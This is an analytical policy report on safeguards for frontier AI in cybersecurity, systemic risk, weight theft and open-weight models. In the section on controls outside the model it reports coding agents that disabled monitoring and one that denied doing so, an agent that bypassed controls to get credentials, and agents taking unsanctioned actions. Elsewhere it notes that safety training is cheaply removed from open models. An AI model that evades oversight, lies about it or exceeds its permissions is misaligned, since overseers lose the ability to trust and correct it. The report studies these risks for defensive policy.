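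Monitoring requires records, but some customers have agreements that OpenAI will keep none of their data. OpenAI warned in April that these customers might not get the permissive models, especially if they reached them through another company's platform, where OpenAI can see less about who is using them and why. These customers can now use GPT-6 Cyber only after setting up a separate form of safety processing. This is a reasonable requirement for the most permissive model, although a security firm handling a client's secrets may dislike it.

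### Anthropic's restricted release

Anthropic at first withheld an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. When it announced the model on April 7, 2026, it offered access only to members of Project Glasswing, a group that included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic limited access because the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not first try it on their own products. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number of organisations with access at about 40 and contrasted this with OpenAI's much wider access.

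Anthropic was guarding against misuse by attackers, and OpenAI against leaving defenders without access. Restricting a model to a small group prevents outsiders from getting around its refusals, which Anthropic did not trust at that point. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it conceded that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. But a restricted release leaves out most defenders. OpenAI reached far more of them and accepted a higher risk that an attacker would get something useful from the public model.

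Since then the two approaches have converged. According to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026), by June Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to its original 50 or so, provided they met its security criteria. It later released its Fable models to the public, with stricter safeguards than Mythos has. On October 6 it opened a verification programme with three tiers: Defense Access for work such as incident response, Red Team Access for authorised attacks, and Specialized Access, which has the fewest safeguards. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that existing members will move to the Specialized tier.

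Both companies now sell their strongest models to the public with cyber restrictions and lift some of them for vetted customers. Anthropic's public safeguards still look strict, since even its Defense tier blocked 92% of the test tasks. Whether that is too strict depends on how many of those tasks a defender who never carries out attacks would need.

### What the head start has achieved

A restricted release is meant to give defenders a head start, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. Neither company expects that head start to last. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

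Finding flaws has gone very well. Anthropic said that Glasswing uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, which it called an undercount because only some of the partners had answered its survey. It has not published a total for fixes, but there are signs that large partners fixed what they found. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

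Open-source software is easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic scans it, reports flaws privately to the maintainers, who are often volunteers, and publishes running totals. Openwall (2026) preserved the totals for May 22, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November 2.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
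| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled, even though the share patched doubled. Over these 164 days, Anthropic's total of reported flaws rose by 3,491 and its total of patched flaws by 532, or more than six reports for every patch. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. Flaws in the table count as patched once maintainers release a fix, even if users haven't installed it.

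The security firm VulnCheck reached a harsher result from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Its report, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that 4,866 others were reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. The sum, 5,083, nearly matches Anthropic's total of reported flaws, but VulnCheck's count means maintainers have fixed 4% of them, compared with 12% by Anthropic's count.

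The ledger may lag behind the actual number of fixes, because Anthropic keeps most details of a flaw hidden there until its disclosure period ends, and a patch could come out before then. VulnCheck's claim that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes between September and November holds only for the ledger. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's summary page showed 421 patched flaws. By November it showed 629, an increase of 208. Garrity is still right that a company asking for trust should publish two sets of figures that agree.

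Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism but objects that another part reads more into Anthropic's numbers than they show. Two of VulnCheck's comparisons are indeed misleading. It compares the 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, which gives a fix rate of 0.6%, but most of those findings are unreviewed suspicions that no maintainer has seen. It also treats a jump in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings. As of September, maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence that others find the same flaws. If other researchers can find these flaws independently, attackers can too.

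Human review is the bottleneck. Anthropic pays outside firms to check findings, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% as real. That rate includes flaws that someone had already reported and ones that maintainers will probably never bother to fix. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The backlog may therefore be less serious than its size suggests.

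In October, Anthropic began to let maintainers opt in to receiving bug reports from a scanner without outside review (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). This gets warnings out sooner but moves the checking to the maintainers, who were already the slowest part of the process. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, looked at 34 published reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had nine left to assess.

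Shorter deadlines will soon add to the pressure on maintainers. Anthropic normally gives them 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and may add 14 days if they are making progress. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company plans a 30-day period for serious flaws from January 2027. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are about to find the same flaws anyway, but if maintainers cannot keep up, more flaws will become public before they are patched.

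VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and doubts that the danger was ever as great as advertised. But the number would also be low if the head start had worked, since its purpose is to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them.

On these numbers, the head start has helped companies that own their software and employ people to repair it, but it has done much less for open-source projects. Extending it would do little to change that. Six more months at the recent pace would add about 590 patches, and doubling the pace would add the same number without withholding the models for longer. Money and staff for maintainers, or AI tools that produce patches they can trust, would therefore help more than longer exclusive access.

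### Withholding a weakness in cryptography

Whoever finds a flaw in a program can usually report it to someone who can fix it. Flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, are harder to fix because thousands of products may use the same algorithm and nobody can patch them all at once. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do with a finding of this kind.

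In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On November 30, the company announced a theoretical attack on new standards designed to resist quantum computers, and independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Publishing such results lets other experts check them and does defenders little harm.

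The companies handled a separate discovery differently. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new quantum-resistant standards, known as post-quantum cryptography.

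OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms or said whether the finding breaks them or only weakens the assumptions behind them.

The companies said they had already restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned, and to strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

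Secrecy also has drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly contradictory warnings. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to upgrade their encryption faster because of what AI companies had privately told it. The same day, it joined two other government bodies in denying any "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged. Johnson attributes the increasingly dire rumours online to the lack of detail.

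Withholding the method was probably right, because publishing it would have helped attackers immediately, while defenders will need months or years to replace the algorithms. Defenders can also follow the main advice, to adopt the new standards, without knowing how the attack works. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify, because an organisation with hundreds of systems to upgrade would like to know which to upgrade first. But naming the algorithms would show every capable research group where to look.

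The companies' joint statement mentions telling only the US government, so defenders elsewhere depend on what that government passes on. The NSA protects American networks but also gathers foreign intelligence, so it might have a use for a weakness that others don't know about. The companies could reduce this concern by setting a fixed date for telling the makers of affected products, or allied governments, but they announced none.

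Anthropic already has a way to make its secrecy more accountable. For each flaw in its open-source ledger, it publishes a hash, a short digital fingerprint computed from the hidden details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once they are published, anyone can use it to check that Anthropic hasn't changed them. The joint statement contained nothing similar, though a hash of the cryptography findings would let outsiders confirm later what the companies had known in December.

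Like other blocks by topic, the promised restriction on helping with attacks would also obstruct legitimate work. Cryptographers test an algorithm by trying to break it, and the companies themselves wrote that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". A model that refuses all such work would be useless to people who design replacement algorithms, so cryptography will probably need vetted access as well.

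### Large firms, stolen accounts and open-weight models

Vetting tends to favour organisations that are already well protected. Glasswing began with some of the richest companies in the world, and most individuals cannot get OpenAI's Red tier. OpenAI said in September that it would extend Astra's advanced cyber abilities to the Blue tier, but in late November Blue users were still using Astra under the standard safeguards. An independent researcher who is as good at finding flaws as a bank's security team may still have to use a weaker model or put up with more refusals.

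OpenAI has responded by paying for wider access. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. Water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers get priority. OpenAI had already approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by the time of the announcement. A town's water supplier may have nobody who could use even a free cyber model, so OpenAI also lets approved security firms use the models on their clients' behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that access stays with the security firm. This arrangement works well for small organisations that need protection, but it does less for independent researchers, who want to do the work themselves.

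The more organisations a developer approves, the more accounts there are to steal or misuse. For illustration, if each of 2,000 approved organisations had a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, there would be about 20 such incidents a year. Security keys make theft much harder, and enabling the special access only for particular people and projects limits what a thief would gain. Neither measure stops an approved employee who decides to attack someone. Logging partners' work, agreeing limits on what they may test and adding human oversight would help to catch that employee, though possibly only after some damage. The damage from many cyberattacks can be repaired, so this risk is easier to accept than a similar risk involving a contagious pathogen. For the most permissive models, it is still a good reason to approve fewer organisations and monitor them more closely.

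Open-weight models limit how long these safeguards can work, because an attacker who can download a model with strong cyber abilities doesn't need to pass a check or steal an account. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access in February, it expected many such models to be widely available soon, some of them open-weight. Security Affairs quotes a similar prediction from Anthropic about models as capable as Mythos Preview.

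The companies reply that a delay of months is worthwhile if defenders use it. This is true, but the delay helps only to the extent that people fix flaws before it ends. If an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview had appeared on November 2, its users could have searched for the 4,458 open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported but maintainers had not yet patched. Refusing the same help to unvetted defenders after that would have protected few people and slowed the repairs. Developers should therefore regularly compare their restrictions with what open-weight models can do, and relax those that mainly hinder defenders.

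## Choosing safeguards for systemic risk

Safeguards in biology and cybersecurity mostly try to separate dangerous users from harmless ones. This does little against many systemic risks, where the harm may come from the model itself or from thousands of people using it as intended. The right safeguards also depend on whether a regulator means systemic risk as European law defines it or as economists understand it.

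### The EU's definition, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU AI Act's official definition of systemic risk, which has three conditions.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The Act describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so an unchanged model that met it in 2024 may not meet it in 2026. On a strict reading, a danger is not specific to the newest models if older models pose it just as much.

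The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", though the definition sets no numerical threshold for "significant". The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the developer of a model, through the firms that build products on it, to the organisations and people who use those products. This clause comes closest to the economists' meaning of systemic risk, but it describes harm that spreads from a model to its users rather than from one institution to another, as when one bank's failure causes another's.

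The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* shows that legislators also considered harm that spreads from one system to another. It mentions disruptions of critical sectors, and events that set off a chain reaction affecting an entire city, field of activity or community. But a recital explains a law's purpose and imposes no duty by itself. In the code of practice, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists cascading effects only among the "contributing" characteristics of systemic risk, alongside speed and irreversibility, so a risk can qualify as systemic without cascading.

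Every signatory of the code must assess four risks (CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and look for others. The code's examples of other risks include major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure or economic security. Developers therefore assess spreading failure only if they decide to include it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that providers set their own level of acceptable risk, but must do so before they have a particular release to defend.

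### Harmful manipulation and loss of control

The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises long conversations and people who do not realise they are being influenced.

A classifier that reads single requests is poorly suited to detecting a coordinated influence campaign. A request for a friendly message to undecided voters is ordinary political work. If 500 accounts each ask for 40 such messages a day, they produce 20,000 in total, but each account looks like a small marketing firm. Monitoring can find the campaign only if it compares accounts, for instance by looking for shared payment details or the same themes at the same hours. Social networks may notice the campaign sooner because they can see where the messages go. Gradual persuasion by the model itself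 is similarly hard to detect, since each reply may be mild and only the whole conversation shows the direction.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible causes. Loss of control can happen without a harmful request, so checking users' identities doesn't help, and refusal training is a weak protection if the fault is in the model's own behaviour.

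Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine effective human control and grades it from low to critical. This definition is narrower than the code's description. An organisation can also lose control by coming to depend on a system. If a hospital can no longer admit patients without its AI system, its staff may be unwilling to switch the system off, even if the model follows every instruction.

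The four questions asked about biology and cybersecurity have these answers here:

| Question | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control | Spreading failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could cause it? | States, political campaigns, fraudsters or the model itself | The model, without any harmful request | Often nobody who means harm, sometimes an attacker |
| How much similar use is legitimate? | Most persuasive writing | Nearly all work by AI agents | Nearly all |
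| Can the harm be undone? | Partly, but nobody can take back a vote | Usually, while someone can still stop the model | Often, but not a missed treatment or money that has gone for good |
| Who else could stop it? | Social networks, election authorities, journalists | The organisation running the agent and its cloud provider | The organisations that depend on the model, and their regulators |

In biology and cybersecurity, the developer can at least see the dangerous request. For failures that spread, the model's customers are best placed to act because they know what they use it for and what would happen if it stopped working.

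### How a failure spreads

The simplest cause is that many organisations rely on one model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 lenders use AI to assess borrowers, and that any model has a 1% chance per year of a serious fault. If every lender has its own model and the faults are independent, an average of one lender a year is affected, and the chance of ten or more being affected in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all 100 share one model, the average is still one lender a year, but all 100 misjudge their borrowers together in about one year out of 100. Each lender's own risk is the same in both cases, so a lender that considers only its own risk has no reason to worry about sharing a model.

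Failures can also build up when AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) act on each other's output. For example, a shop's agent might order 20% more than it expects to sell, as a precaution. The wholesaler's agent treats that order as real demand and adds another 20%, and so do three more agents up the supply chain. The last one orders about two and a half times what customers wanted (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). None of the five agents did anything that a filter should block, so somebody would have to compare the first order with the last to detect the problem.

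Attackers can cause a spreading failure by striking software that many organisations share. *Microsoft's AI safety framework treats AI agents as insider risks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a researcher using OpenAI's Codex agent found a critical flaw in OpenJDK, an open-source version of the Java programming platform, in about an hour. The researcher had a working attack roughly two hours later, after spending less than $200. A classifier might catch an attacker at that stage, but it can't help at the next stage, when thousands of organisations have to install the same repair at once.

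### Controls outside the model

Microsoft's December 2026 policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* proposes layered safeguards for agents. Every agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. Controls outside the model would enforce those limits, monitor consequential actions and keep records that others can verify. Systems that could do great damage would also need an externally controlled "safety brake" that could pause, isolate or terminate unauthorised activity.

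The controls go outside the model because nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably follow instructions. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Zorz, agents took unsanctioned actions because the limits were only in their written instructions and the network did not enforce them. Guidance from Canada's AI Safety Institute names a badly configured test environment as the main cause of seven of eight documented containment failures. Microsoft counts one of its own products among the year's failures, an agent for its Azure cloud service that bypassed controls to obtain login credentials. These findings are encouraging in one respect, because engineers do know how to configure a network.

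Records also need to be kept separate from the agent they describe. In 2026, two OpenAI coding agents disabled alerts or removed a monitoring connection, and one of them denied it. A log that an agent can edit is therefore poor evidence of what the agent did. Microsoft wants logs that people can read and that reveal tampering.

Narrow permissions are weaker when several agents work together. If one agent can read customer records and another can send email, together they can leak the records, although neither could do so alone. Giving each agent its own identity helps investigators reconstruct such a leak, but to prevent it, someone must review the agents' combined permissions before switching them on.

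A brake is useful only if people are willing to use it. Microsoft asks for evidence that the brake works independently of the AI, that the AI cannot override it, and that someone has tested it under realistic conditions. A realistic test should include the consequences of stopping. If an electricity company uses an agent to balance supply and demand, shutting it down without a replacement could cause the blackout the brake was meant to prevent. The company needs a backup, which may be another supplier's model, simpler software, or staff who still know how to do the job by hand.

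Spare suppliers also make a failure of the whole system less likely. If the 100 lenders split evenly between two models whose faults are independent, the chance that some lenders fail in a given year roughly doubles, from 1% to about 2%, but the chance that all of them fail falls from 1% to 0.01%. A regulator would usually accept that trade-off. The calculation fails if the two suppliers trained their models on similar data or rent computers from the same cloud company, because the models' faults are no longer independent.

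Stress tests can reveal such hidden connections. In finance, a supervisor describes a crisis and asks every bank to show that it would survive. A similar exercise for AI could assume that a widely used model is unavailable for a week. A harder version would assume that the model keeps running but gives wrong answers, since a backup supplier doesn't help until someone notices the failure. Microsoft proposes exercises for severe incidents, along with continuity and recovery plans. It also wants sector regulators to require critical infrastructure operators to test whether essential services keep running under persistent automated attack. Those tests would cover attacks well, but regulators should also require tests for failures that no attacker caused.

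The last of these safeguards is incident sharing. If ten hospitals each see a few odd results from the same model, each may blame its own staff, and only someone who receives all ten reports can see the pattern. Microsoft's proposal would require companies to give the government initial notice of a critical incident within 72 hours of confirming it, through a single point of contact. Once another company has deployed a model, that company, rather than the developer, would generally have to report. This puts the duty on whoever sees the damage first, but it also benefits Microsoft, which sells AI to many such companies.

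The mandatory part covers only stolen weights, containment failures with consequences for national security, and safeguard failures that substantially cause significant harm to someone else. A faulty update that misled 100 lenders would not clearly fit any of these categories. Microsoft would leave near misses and warning signs to a separate, protected channel. That channel is more valuable for dealing with failures that spread, because it would cover early signs such as odd results from a hospital.

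The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider, because it includes any malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly causes serious harm to health, property or the environment. But disruption to critical infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible", so an AI fault that stopped a country's trains for a day would not meet that part of the definition.

### The outages of November 2026

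A week of failures in November 2026 gave a rough idea of how these safeguards would perform. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected the organisations' explanations for the failures in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email, Teams and other workplace tools worldwide | A server upgrade, and a hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
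| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | All US departures, for more than four hours | A malfunction in the agency's network |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments by its customers and others | A software bug affecting internal hardware |
| November 17 | Apple | Music, App Store and support services | An internal update |
| November 17 | National Security Agency | An internal network for classified information | Scheduled maintenance, according to the agency |

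The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also denied that AI or agents had caused its outage. These statements come from the organisations that failed, and few of them gave details. But nothing public contradicts them, so it would be wrong to count the week as an AI disaster.

AI did play an indirect part in one case. It had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many of the world's websites, and in October the authorities urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that after the resulting patches some systems did "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. His account fits the agency's own, since organisations often install patches during scheduled maintenance. No capability threshold or classifier would have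 interrupted this process, because every step was legitimate and the AI was being used for defence.

Slower and more careful patching might have helped. An organisation with 10,000 computers can install an update on 100 of them first, so that a fault which shows within a day breaks only those 100. The other 9,900 stay open to attack for another day. Testing the update this way would probably not have saved Microsoft, because its defect had gone unnoticed since the summer. Customers can protect themselves against faults of that kind by having a second way to communicate and work.

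Zorz notes that Microsoft concedes that the rush to release patches has squeezed testing and led to outages. The company wants governments to buy only from vendors whose products update themselves by default and who meet patch deadlines, with shorter deadlines for flaws that are easier to exploit. The graduated deadlines are sensible. Automatic updates close holes quickly at organisations with no security staff, but they also deliver a faulty patch to everyone at once. A buyer that imposes the deadlines should therefore also require staged releases and a tested way to reverse updates.

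### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's own incident report. The attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers, partly by posing as an employer. On October 20 they used one compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two more developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials against the service that authorises transfers, and drained one currency from five of the exchange's online wallets within four minutes.

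Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attack was conventional except for its use of the victim's AI, rather than the attackers' own. Segal sells protection against fake video calls and so has an interest in the story, but the published sequence of events supports the point. It is harder to say how much the tool mattered, because the attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached the other two without AI.

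Refusal training would have been a doubtful defence, because a request from a stolen account looks to an internal tool like a request from the engineer who owns it. The day before Binance published its report, Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a lawyer writing for the Korean outlet iNews24, argued that in general a valid login does not show that the task is authorised. Lee recommends separate permissions for viewing and changing data, and for drafting and sending messages, to limit the damage a deceived AI tool can do.

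Binance seems to have learned the same lesson. *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Binance's co-chief executive said the company had loosened some permissions while pushing to adopt AI. It will now restrict staff to the information they need for their jobs and have three outside firms audit its security. This is the best evidence in the case for limiting permissions, because it comes from the company that had relaxed them.

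Good outside logs might have let Binance notice the intrusion during the nine days between the takeover of the developers' systems and the theft. A brake on the AI tool would have been useless by October 29, because the final step relied on stolen credentials and a script. Stopping that step required an automatic brake on the transfers themselves, such as a cap on how much can leave per minute, because four minutes is too short for a person to investigate and decide.

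Segal also points out that employees may not report a suspected fake job interview, because they would have to admit that they were looking for another job and used a work laptop to do it. Segal recommends promising in advance that nobody will be punished for reporting such a mistake. This promise costs almost nothing, and technical controls can't replace it.

Losses of this size can spread when customers panic. Binance had replaced 98% of the stolen tokens by early November and promised to cover customers' losses. Customers still withdrew a net $5.2 billion in the 46 hours after withdrawals resumed, as Chae Dong-su (2026) reported for the Korean outlet Wikitree. An exchange with smaller reserves might have failed and lost its customers' money. Financial reserves are therefore also a safeguard against spreading failure, although they are unrelated to AI.

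### Can a model's capability define a systemic threshold?

*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, questions whether the training compute that the Act relies on is a sufficient or even a necessary measure of risk. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, but warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years. They suggested, among other remedies, that the Commission explore thresholds based on capability.

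There is a good case for basing safeguards on a model's capabilities, because a developer can test them before release but can only guess the number of future users. Two of the four specified risks also clearly depend on capability. A model that cannot plan or deceive is unlikely to resist being shut down, and one that writes clumsy propaganda will persuade few people.

The case is much weaker for spreading failure. Recital 110 states that systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach. In practice, these can have opposite effects on risk. Suppose a mediocre model has a 2% chance per year of a serious fault and five hospitals rely on it. On average, the fault affects 0.1 hospitals a year. A better model halves the chance to 1%, but 50 hospitals adopt it. The average rises to 0.5, five times as high, even though the model is twice as reliable. Laboratory tests of the two models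 would not reveal this increase because it comes from wider adoption.

The code partly accounts for the problem. In its chapter, the European Commission lists the number of business users and interactions between AI systems as possible sources of risk, and asks signatories to consider, where foreseeable, the software that customers will build the model into. But the chapter applies to model providers, not to the systems others build from their models, and its tiers must be based on capabilities. A developer may know that 60 banks are its customers but not whether they use the model to approve loans or write newsletters, and each bank knows only how it uses the model itself.

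Capability thresholds are therefore reasonable for loss of control. They are also reasonable for manipulation, though harder to apply, because Microsoft's definition includes the words "at scale" and so depends on more than the model. Failures that spread need a threshold based on exposure instead. It could combine the share of a critical sector that relies on one model, the actions the model may take without approval, and the time the sector could keep working without it. The sector's supervisor would have to set this threshold, because no single company has the figures. A banking supervisor could begin by asking every bank which model it uses for lending decisions and how many days it could operate without that model.

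## Covering stolen weights, open models and internal use

Classifiers and account checks run on the developer's computers, so they protect only the developer's own service. They do not cover copies run elsewhere after a thief steals the weights or the developer publishes them. The developer's own staff also often run models with the safeguards switched off.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of building it. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts to list 38 ways to steal weights and define five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

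| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of who used them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights stored only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and the company's own insiders | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, and two independent layers of security |
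| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for weights in production use, and eight independent layers |

A company has to add new kinds of protection to get from SL3 to SL4. Against criminals and insiders, it mainly has to make the weights difficult to copy and reduce the number of people who can reach them. States have large stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about, so at SL4 RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. The company has to build its protections into specialised hardware, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centres. RAND judged that eight of the 38 attack methods were probably feasible for state-level attackers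 but not for anyone weaker.

The limit on outgoing data is a good example of such a protection. In a hypothetical case, copying 2 terabytes of model weights would take 23 days if the hardware let out 1 megabyte a second, but less than six hours at 100 megabytes a second. Some of RAND's experts thought these limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They disagreed even more about the top security levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others that no system would seriously hinder the most capable states.

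RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to reach it, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) offers a first version of the detailed requirements. Nevo also warns that AI will strengthen attackers who have fewer resources. If so, a company that meets SL3 today could become vulnerable to criminals even if its security stays the same.

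Developers disclose little about which security level they meet. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart gave only a personal estimate because the information was "not publicly stated anywhere". Anthropic's two-person rule for access to the weights resembles a measure RAND lists for SL3, and its limit on outgoing data resembles one for SL4. But having some of a level's measures does not mean meeting that level, because each level also includes all the controls of the levels below it, and a thief needs only one gap. A regulator should therefore ask for an outside assessment against a named level rather than a list of measures.

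If a company can stop criminals but not states from stealing its model, the remaining risk depends on the domain. The lower biology thresholds concern novices, and a state that steals a model has little reason to share it with them, so security against criminals removes much of that danger. It removes much less in cybersecurity, where states are among the most capable attackers. Even if the weights were perfectly protected, a rival could learn how to build a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on some of this know-how in a brief conversation.

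### What travels with open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, guarding its own copy no longer protects anyone. Filtering the training data and refusal training still have some effect because they shaped the weights. A developer can also publish its classifiers alongside the model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that users can trivially disable them.

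Refusals are not much harder to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama model using less than $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Users can also accidentally weaken refusals when they adapt a model for ordinary work.

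A developer also cannot take a model back once it has published the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights is misdirected, because many companies let customers train their closed models further, and researchers have removed safeguards that way too. This is a good reason to supervise these training services, but a company can monitor or shut down its own service, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy of a model.

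### Filtering the training data

If a model never learned dangerous information, an attacker cannot unlock it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well keeping such information out of the training data works by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers in its weights, and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the others, a program first searched the text for terms common in research related to biological threats. The strictest filter discarded every document it flagged, about 8% of those in the main training phase. A less strict version passed some flagged documents to a classifier for a second check, which took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

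The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The original questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance in that version, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline.

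O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the material they had missed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

This training still uses only about 1/1,800 as much text as the models originally learned from. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing power to undo the filter would now cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expected suitable text to be the greater obstacle, because the harmless research dataset and its questions had cost more than $200,000 to produce. That obstacle is more serious for a novice than for a trained biologist who knows what to collect.

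A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it in a document, and no defence the researchers tried withstood a combination of attacks. The study's models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and the questions tested knowledge, not the ability to guide laboratory work. Cybersecurity may be much harder to filter than biology because, as Casper and colleagues note, knowledge of attack and defence is closely intertwined.

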